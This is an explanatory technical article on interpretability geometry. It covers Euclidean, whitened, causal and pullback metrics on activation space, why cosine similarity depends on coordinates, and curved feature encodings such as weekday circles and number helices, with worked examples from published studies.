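# Measuring distance in a neural network's activation space: Euclidean, Fisher and pullback metrics

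## Activations, directions and what a distance assumes

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation, which it passes to the next. Since the list has a fixed length, researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with one axis per number, called the activation space. They need a rule for distance to say which activations are close together, or how far they must move one before the network behaves differently. They usually use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance a ruler measures, but they disagree about whether it suits activation space.

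Most of this work concerns language models of the transformer type. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running vector for each token through all its layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two updates to it:

h′ = h + a + m

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The activation after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, which is why so many researchers study it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries.

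At the end the model turns the last activation h into a prediction. It holds a vector γ for every token y in its vocabulary, and computes a score hᵀγ_y: multiply matching entries, then add up the products. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | h) = exp(hᵀγ_y) / Σ exp(hᵀγ_y′), with the sum running over all tokens y′

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

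### The linear representation hypothesis and its tools

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept's strength as distance along that direction. An activation is then roughly h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, each v is the direction of one concept and each x is its strength. The idea owes much to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper from Anthropic with popularizing the name. The survey counts 612 papers that use the name as of December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

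People use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to mean several things. A strong version holds that all of a network's features are directions, and a weak version holds that some are. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three further readings in the literature, each with a standard tool. The first is that the differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all point the same way. The second is that a linear function of the activation can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept.

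Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(uᵀu) is the length of u

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

A linear probe reads a property from an activation by computing a score:

s(h) = wᵀh + b

Researchers collect activations with known labels, say from French and English sentences, and fit the weights w and the offset b so that 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) matches the probability of the label. A score s of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two.

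A steering vector changes behaviour. During the forward pass, the experimenter replaces h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. The commonest recipe for v is a difference of averages. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from an interpretability company, gives truthfulness as its example: average the activations from several true statements, then subtract the average from similar but false ones.

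Not all of these tools assume a distance. Adding a vector requires only addition, and a probe requires only a weighted sum. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that none of the common formulations of the hypothesis needs a notion of length or angle. But some of the methods used to gather evidence for it do. A cosine requires both lengths and angles, as does principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. A difference of averages requires neither. Steering requires a notion of length only when someone compares the sizes of pushes along different vectors. Doubling α doubles a push along one v, but calling that push "as large as" a push along another vector requires a way to compare lengths in different directions.

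### Inner products and metrics

An inner product is such a ruler. It takes two vectors and returns a number, and on a space of n dimensions it always has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀGv

where G is a symmetric n × n matrix for which uᵀGu is positive unless u is zero. The length of u is √(uᵀGu), the distance between two points is the length of their difference, and two vectors are perpendicular when uᵀGv = 0. If G is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula shrinks to uᵀv, which is the Euclidean choice. The cosine formula above therefore contains a hidden I three times over, once on top and once in each length.

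Another G can give very different lengths and angles. In a plane, for example, G could be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10,000. The step (1, 0) still has length 1, but the step (0, 1) has length 100. The steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in Euclidean geometry, but under this G their inner product is 1 − 10,000 = −9,999 and their cosine is −0.9998, so they point in almost exactly opposite directions.

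Such a matrix might be useful if the network's output were a hundred times more sensitive to the second coordinate than to the first. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They write that methods built on linear representations tend to assume a flat geometry without stating it, and they see little reason to expect that assumption to hold. They prefer to count two activations as close when the model does similar things with them.

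A single fixed G is still a mild departure from Euclid. Stretch the second axis by a factor of 100 and an ordinary ruler gives all the right lengths again; straight lines are still the shortest paths. Whitened inner products, which take G from the spread of the data, are of this kind. A metric in the full sense lets the matrix change from place to place, so that G(h) is the ruler for small steps that start at h. To find the length of a path, cut it into short steps, measure each with the G that holds at that spot, and add up. In the limit this becomes

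L = ∫₀¹ √( ḣ(t)ᵀ G(h(t)) ḣ(t) ) dt

where h(t) is the position at time t and ḣ(t) the velocity. (Strictly, a metric gives every non-zero step a positive length. Interpretability researchers also use the word for rules under which some steps have length zero.)

When G varies from point to point, the shortest path may bend. For example, suppose a stretch of open ground contains a square bog, two metres on a side, where each metre of walking counts as ten. G is I outside the bog and 100 times I inside it. Two people stand on opposite sides of the bog, each a metre from the middle of the nearest edge. The straight route between them has length 1 + 20 + 1 = 22, while the route around the two upper corners has length √2 + 2 + √2, about 4.8. The route around the corners is a geodesic, a path that no small adjustment can shorten. Its mirror image around the lower corners is also a geodesic, which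 is why the definition requires only a locally shortest path.

Ordinary steering adds more and more of a fixed vector to an activation, which moves it along a straight line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that straight lines are the geodesics of the Euclidean metric, G = I. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the experimenter's real choice is which metric to use, and that the route between two activations follows from it. On that view, ordinary steering uses the Euclidean metric by default.

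### Vectors and covectors

Software stores a probe's weights and a steering vector the same way, as lists of n numbers, but they are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement, and its entries are the amounts it adds to each coordinate of an activation. A probe's weights form a covector, a linear function that takes a displacement and returns the change in the probe's score.

Suppose flour costs €1 a kilogram and butter €10 a kilogram. A change to the basket, such as two more kilograms of flour and one less of butter, is a vector. The price list (1, 10) is a covector, and applying it to that change gives the change in the bill, 2 − 10 = −8 euros. Someone who wants to raise the bill could treat the price list itself as a change to the basket, adding one kilogram of flour and ten of butter. This does raise the bill. But if the shop quoted butter by the gram, the same prices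 would be written as (1, 0.01), and the same method would add something completely different, one kilogram of flour and a hundredth of a gram of butter.

What is missing is a rule for when two changes to the basket count as equally large. Given such a rule G, there is a definite answer to the question of which step of length 1 raises the score wᵀh fastest. It points along

v = G⁻¹w

If G is I, the best direction is w itself, so adding a probe's weights to an activation again assumes the Euclidean metric. With the stretched plane from before and w = (1, 1), the best direction is (1, 0.0001). Moving along it raises the score by about 1 per unit of length, while moving along the Euclidean direction (1, 1) raises it by only 0.02.

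Park and colleagues call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch, because a probe is a covector and an activation is a vector. Yao and colleagues state the point as a proposition that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning covectors into vectors, except the one that sends everything to zero, stays consistent under every invertible linear change of coordinates. Turning a probe into a vector therefore requires an inner product, which the vector space alone does not supply.

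Adding a positive multiple α of a probe's weight vector w to an activation h always raises the probe's score, since wᵀ(h + αw) = wᵀh + α‖w‖². With a large enough α, the probability the probe assigns to the desired concept gets close to 1. But the same is true of every direction v with wᵀv > 0, which is half of all directions. These directions differ in what else they change, and the probe contains no information about those other changes.

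### A curved feature is one claim, a non-Euclidean space another

So far we have discussed metrics on the whole activation space. Much of the recent interest in geometry began with the discovery that some features lie on curves, for instance days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. Claims about the metric of the space and claims about the shape of these curves need different evidence.

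(a) As the value of a feature varies, the activations move along a curve or a curved surface.

(b) The right way to measure steps in the surrounding space is with some metric other than the Euclidean one.

A circle on a flat sheet of paper satisfies (a) without (b). Suppose the seven weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Monday to Tuesday is 0.87 in a straight line and 0.90 along the circle, while Monday to Thursday is 1.95 in a straight line and 2.69 along the circle. Only the distances along the circle have the same one-to-three ratio as the number of days, which is a good reason to prefer on-manifold distance for questions about weekdays. But both kinds of distance can be measured with an ordinary ruler, using many short steps to follow the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues compute distance along their fitted curves the same way, by adding up Euclidean steps.

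The earlier plane, in which the second direction counts 100 times more, gives an example of (b) without (a). Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). These points are evenly spaced on a straight line, which is also a geodesic under G. But a change of 0.05 in the second coordinate has length 5 under G, while the feature's whole range has length 3. The point (0, 0.05) is therefore farther from the origin than (3, 0) under G, although its Euclidean distance from the origin is sixty times smaller.

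Both claims can hold at once, and then they interact. When the weekday circle lies in the stretched plane, a small turn at the top of the circle runs along the axis that contributes less to distance. The same turn at the side runs along the other axis and is a hundred times longer. Days spaced at equal angles around the circle are therefore no longer equal distances apart.

The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Oozeer and colleagues observe that steering along a fitted curve is Riemannian, because the curve has a metric of its own. If s(u) is the point on the curve at coordinate u, and J is the Jacobian of s (the matrix of its rates of change), that metric is JᵀJ. They are correct, but every smooth curve in flat space has such a metric, including the paper circle, so this doesn't support (b). Wurgaft and colleagues propose a version of (b) by defining a metric on the entire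 activation space that makes paths longer where they cross regions far from natural activations, like the bog. They expect its geodesics to agree with those of a metric based on the model's outputs, but we can't tell from the curve's shape whether they do. Looking at where activations lie is enough for (a), but supporting an output-based version of (b) requires moving activations away from their usual positions and observing what the network does.

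(a) does not by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis either, at least in one respectable reading. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He regards the second as the deeper property, and a circle can have it. Each point on the circle is then the end of a ray from zero, and moving out along the ray makes that weekday more intense. A circle does refute the strong claim that every feature is a single direction.

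### Distances between outputs

Anyone who wants to judge activations by their effects needs a way to compare two output distributions. There are two common ones. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows without limit as Q's probability for an outcome that is likely under P approaches zero. The order of P and Q matters, so KL is not a true distance. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), using natural logarithms, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.37.

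The Hellinger distance takes square roots first:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) ‖√P − √Q‖

Hellinger distance is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.32 for the same pair. Up to a constant factor, it is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, which makes it convenient for curve fitting and averaging. The square roots also give more weight to changes in rare events. Moving one percentage point of probability from one token to another gives a Hellinger distance of 0.007 if both tokens started at 50%, and 0.030, about four times as much, if the receiving token started at 1%.

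KL divergence and Hellinger distance can rank pairs of distributions differently when the changes are large. For very small changes, KL in either order is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the choice between them hardly matters. Both then define the Fisher metric, up to a constant factor.

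## Why cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates

A cosine requires an inner product, and the usual formula uses the Euclidean one in the coordinates where the network stores its activations. Those coordinates don't determine which inner product is right, because we can often change them, and most of the cosines with them, without changing anything the network computes.

Suppose a layer produces h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Pick any invertible matrix D, replace h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The next layer still gets the same result:

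(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

The inner product of two activations u and v, however, goes from uᵀv to

(Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀ(DᵀD)v

An ordinary cosine in the new coordinates is therefore the same as a cosine in the old ones with G = DᵀD.

Take u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), whose cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. Applying D = diag(1, 10), which stretches the second axis by ten, gives (1, 0) and (1, 10), whose cosine is 1/√101, or 0.10. The network's output can stay the same if the next layer's weights are rescaled to match. For example, weights of (2, 3) give v an output of 5, and after the stretch, weights of (2, 0.3) give 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, which is also 5. Stretching the first axis by ten instead would raise the cosine to 0.995. More generally, for any two vectors that don't lie on one line, and any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, some invertible matrix gives them that cosine.

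Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, took a small network trained to classify handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix, and put the inverse into the final classifier. The two versions made the same predictions, and their scores differed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, they changed by 0.05.

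Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine, before and after. The average overlap between the two lists (neighbours on both lists divided by neighbours on either) was about 0.72 in both networks. This means that between one and two neighbours in ten were new, fewer than the 28% Cain infers. Two lists of ten that share eight images have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

The algebra guarantees the perfect agreement, but the size of the shifts depends on D, which Cain chose. In a further test on CIFAR-10, Cain varied D's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. When the condition number is 1, D is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and no cosine changes. When it was 20, the average shift was 0.08, and 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour.

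Some models still have the same freedom after training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models, which give every user and every item a vector and predict interest from the dot product of the two. It compares two versions of the penalty on large numbers that such models usually include. In one dimension, a predicted interest of 6 could come from 2 × 3 or from 20 × 0.3. A penalty on the square of the product is 36 either way, so it doesn't determine the scale of either number. A penalty on the sum of the two squares is 13 in the first case and about 400 in the second.

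With the penalty on the product, Steck and colleagues could rescale a trained model so that every item had a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another rescaling gave completely different cosines, and neither changed the predictions. With separate penalties, only rotations remain free, and these don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines measure similarity in meaning well. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, since different layers are often regularised differently.

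### What a transformer's architecture permits

The argument so far assumes that h feeds only into a linear map. Cain did not test transformers but notes that their residual pathways and normalisation layers may restrict the choice of D, and in fact they restrict it quite severely.

Many transformers apply RMSNorm before a layer, dividing the activation by the root mean square of its entries. (RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we can ignore for now.) It turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41), and leaves (1, 1) as it is. Suppose we first multiply the activations by D = diag(1, 10). The first two vectors come out of RMSNorm as before, so the next layer's weights would have to stay the same to preserve their outputs. But (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), which RMSNorm turns into (0.14, 1.41), so no single set of new weights preserves the outputs for all three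 vectors.

Rotations don't have this problem, because they preserve lengths. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream vector. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also allows one overall scale factor. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if the gains are kept as separate parameters, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

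None of these changes alters a cosine. The objection is therefore right for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, because the architecture allows no change equivalent to diag(1, 10).

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite it as RMSNorm applied to a centred stream, which allows the same rotations. If every layer's input from the raw stream passes through LayerNorm, adding the same number to all entries of an activation also has no effect on the output. But it can change the cosine similarity. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, but adding 10 to every entry raises their cosine to 0.99. In such a model, it's safer to centre the activations before comparing them.

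Other parts of the network allow more changes of coordinates. Just after RMSNorm applies its gains, we can multiply one gain by 10 and divide the weights that multiply that coordinate by 10 without changing the model's output. This is the diag(1, 10) example. The same rescaling works between the last normalisation and the token vectors γ, unless the model also uses those vectors as its input embeddings. Park and colleagues generalise this argument. Replacing every γ with Aγ + β and every final activation h with A⁻ᵀh leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, for any invertible A and any fixed β. Since training depends only on the probabilities, they conclude that it does not determine an inner product. Only some of these changes can be made in a real transformer, but rescaling individual coordinates is one of them.

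Attention heads allow an even wider choice of coordinates. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to, and the score is qᵀk. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that these rotations restrict the allowed changes to rotating and rescaling each pair separately, which is still enough to change cosines.

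| Where we read the activation | Changes that preserve the function | Effect on cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | one shared rotation, one overall scale | none |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | the same after centring, plus a constant added to all entries | none after centring |
| Just after a normalisation layer's gains | separate rescaling of each coordinate | cosines change |
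| Queries and keys | any invertible matrix, or separate scaling of each pair if position rotates them | cosines change |

This can have practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that two networks which compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by

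d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries the model actually produces. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. It comes out the same in all the equivalent coordinates.

### Whether training singles out coordinates

One could also reply that training produces one specific set of weights, so the cosines computed with those weights are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than one training run must first show that it is stable across runs.

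Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update to each weight separately, so training with it favours some coordinates over others. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that two rotated copies of a network stay equivalent throughout training with ordinary gradient descent, but not with Adam. In an experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, though no basis was systematically better than another. The meaning of cosines depends on how much training stretches one direction relative to another, which a preference for certain axes doesn't tell us.

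Training may favor coordinates in which cosine similarity is meaningful. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent has a built-in tendency that can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the Euclidean sense. Park and colleagues looked for this in two models, using directions for 27 concepts such as male to female or lower case to upper case. In LLaMA-2, most unrelated concepts were close to perpendicular, which surprised them. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture the concepts' meanings. They suggest Gemma may differ because it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

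### Anisotropy and the length of a text

Even where the architecture fixes the cosine between two activations, the value can be hard to interpret. Activations are often anisotropic, meaning they spread much more in some directions than others, and they often share a large common component. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 vectors from GPT-2 and found an average cosine of 0.997. In GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the average was 0.192. A cosine of 0.99 is therefore slightly below average in GPT-2 but would be unusually high in GloVe.

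The common component also makes cosines depend on the length of the text. To compare two texts, researchers often average the activations over all tokens and take the cosine of the averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's activation as a fixed vector μ plus random noise. Averaging keeps μ and shrinks the noise, so longer texts end up closer to μ and to each other. For texts of m and n tokens the expected cosine is about

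1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

where d is the number of dimensions and σ² is the variance of the noise in each. Their synthetic test used 4,096 dimensions, σ = 1 and a μ of length 10, so ρ is about 41. The formula then gives 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 and 0.96 for two of 1,000. The texts are pure noise in every case.

Mitra and Kumar re-examined the idea that code models process other programming languages through something close to Python. Using 164 problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they measured how much closer each language was to Python than to the others. In four models, the ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer one's explained 52–75% of the variance in this score. For CodeLlama-7B, they repeated the analysis with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of activations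 with the pattern within another. The standardised coefficient on length ratio went from +0.86 to −0.37, and the variance explained by all their predictors fell from 72% to 13%. They interpret this as reversing the conclusion, with Python an outlier instead of a hub.

The length effect is convincing, but their account of Python is less so. They write that Python's short texts inflate its similarity to other languages, but their own formula implies the opposite, since shorter texts have lower cosines. Length may well explain why Python looks closer on some problems than on others, but it doesn't explain why Python would look like a hub at all. CKA doesn't solve the coordinate problem either. Yao and colleagues list it among the quantities that only rotations and uniform scaling leave unchanged, whereas Mitra and Kumar describe it as unaffected by any invertible linear map.

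### Whitening

One proposed repair is to measure everything relative to the spread of the data. Let μ be the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Whitening replaces each activation h with

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

after which the data vary equally in every direction. A cosine between whitened vectors is the same as a cosine with G = Σ⁻¹ between centred ones, sometimes called a Mahalanobis cosine:

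cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

Whitening removes the dependence on D. When D changes the activations, it also changes their covariance from Σ to DΣDᵀ, and the two effects cancel. In the first example, suppose Σ was the identity, so the whitened cosine of u and v was 0.71. Stretching the second axis by ten changes Σ to diag(1, 100) and the vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 10). Whitening then divides the second coordinate by √100 = 10, which gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the cosine is still 0.71.

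Whitening can change the results of a study. Ono and colleagues applied it to a standard test of social bias, which uses cosines to check, for example, whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. Across ten versions of the test and seven models, over 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and some measured biases increased while others decreased. We can't tell from these changes alone which results to believe. But whitening also improved scores on standard word-similarity benchmarks in the most anisotropic models, which is better evidence in its favor.

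But the whitened cosines still depend on the data used to estimate Σ. Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia text. A collection of computer code would give a different Σ and different cosines, though these would also be unaffected by D. Whitening also gives directions in which activations barely vary the same weight as directions in which they vary a lot. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one, whether the low-variance direction carries information or noise.

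A whitened cosine also doesn't determine what a network will do. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a direction for correct reasoning with a direction for refusing harmful requests in two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The whitened cosines averaged about 0.13 in absolute value and were negative from the early or middle layers onward. They inferred that better reasoning pushes activations away from safe behaviour. After they trained the models on reasoning, the larger model's activations moved that way in every layer they had identified as important for safety, but the smaller model's movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero.

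### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues chose their inner product to make causally separable concepts perpendicular, and they call any such inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once.

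To find one without listing thousands of concepts, the authors assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: if we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then arrive at

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors, with every token counted equally. This is whitening again, applied to the output vocabulary instead of to activations.

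The formula also turns a probe into a steering vector. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" works as a probe for gender, and multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a direction to add to the final activation. This is the earlier formula v = G⁻¹w with G = Cov(γ) as the metric on activations. The length of a step is then the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes it makes to the tokens' scores. When Park and colleagues added the male-to-female direction to LLaMA-2's final activation after "Long live the", "queen" rose from fourth place to first and "king" dropped out of the top five. In another test, the same direction raised "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed "King" relative to "king", as it should, since those two differ only in capitalization.

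In d dimensions, an inner product has d(d − 1)/2 + d adjustable numbers, and making d separable concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The other d set the length of each concept. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these lengths and take the simplest option. Suppose u = (1, 0) is a pure change of gender and v = (1, 1) is a change of both gender and language. Stretching the language axis by ten keeps gender and language perpendicular but lowers the cosine of u and v from 0.71 to 0.10.

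Evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. In Park and colleagues' own comparison, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it in both LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B. In LLaMA-2, it also revealed relations that the Euclidean inner product did not, such as the overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, makes this criticism of later work on categories and hierarchies of concepts, and reports similar results from random data.

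Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening in many dimensions can make concepts look separable, so they concentrated on the exceptions. Across 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three newer models, the remaining overlaps followed known similarities between languages. This is better evidence than apparent separability, because chance alone would not produce that pattern. Adding the directions for these contrasts to activations shifted the odds of individual words as expected but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

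All of these tests concern the model's final activations and token vectors. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, and there is no obvious reason why the covariance of the output vocabulary should give the right metric there.

Whitening and the causal inner product also use one fixed matrix for the whole space. They therefore assign a small step in the gender direction the same length after "Long live the", where it can determine whether the model predicts "king" or "queen", as after "two plus two equals", where it should hardly affect the output. A metric that reflects how the model's output changes has to vary from one activation to the next. The pullback metric does this, and it is also unaffected by changes of coordinates.

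## Circles, helices and other curved encodings found in models

A metric doesn't determine where in the space the activations lie. For some features, researchers have found that they lie on a circle, a helix or a sphere, which is claim (a) from the first section. For some of these shapes, the only evidence is a projection or a fitted formula. For others, researchers have also moved activations from one point on the shape to another and seen the model's answer change, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the shape.

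### Weekdays and months

The best-known example is the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The team looked for features that need more than one direction, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle when rebuilt from one group, and the twelve months did the same when rebuilt from another. The team found few other shapes they could interpret and are unsure why.

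To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what random guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

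The researchers then changed the two larger models' representation of the starting day. At the token for that day, they fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a unit circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they set the two circle coordinates to Friday's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a Friday prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

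Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days or months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 8 and 6 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers in this test, a difference that rotation around a twelve-month circle would have lost.

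The two results are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day, and a model that converts days to numbers would also respond to that change. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circle appears at the token for the starting month, and a circle for the answer appears at the final token from about layer 22, but the addition in between doesn't use the circular encoding.

Engels and colleagues thought the weekday circle also had meaningful positions between its seven points, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Gupta and colleagues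 then pushed the weekday's activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally long push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on one day's radius. Gupta and colleagues also collected almost 50,000 web excerpts that end in a weekday. The activations were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven separate clusters.

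Finally, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian to measure how much layer 28 changes after a small change at layer 2. It changed least near the seven days and more between them. This also bears on claim (b), because a metric based on layer 28 would make a step in the middle of an arc longer than the same step near a day. They interpret the weekdays as seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but concede that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural state and that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept. The evidence from web text doesn't depend on sensitivity, and I find no comparable evidence on the other side.

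### Numbers

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models of six to eight billion parameters. In GPT-J, the activations for whole numbers contained strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and their first principal component rose almost steadily from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

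h(a) ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix they fitted by regression. The formula combines a line with four circles. With a single period it would describe an ordinary helix, the shape of a coil spring, so they call the full version a generalized helix. The numbers 7 and 17 have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the line and the circle of period 100.

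They tested the formula by activation patching, which means copying an activation, or a stand-in for it, into a run on a different prompt. They gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose:

| What replaced the activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
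| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

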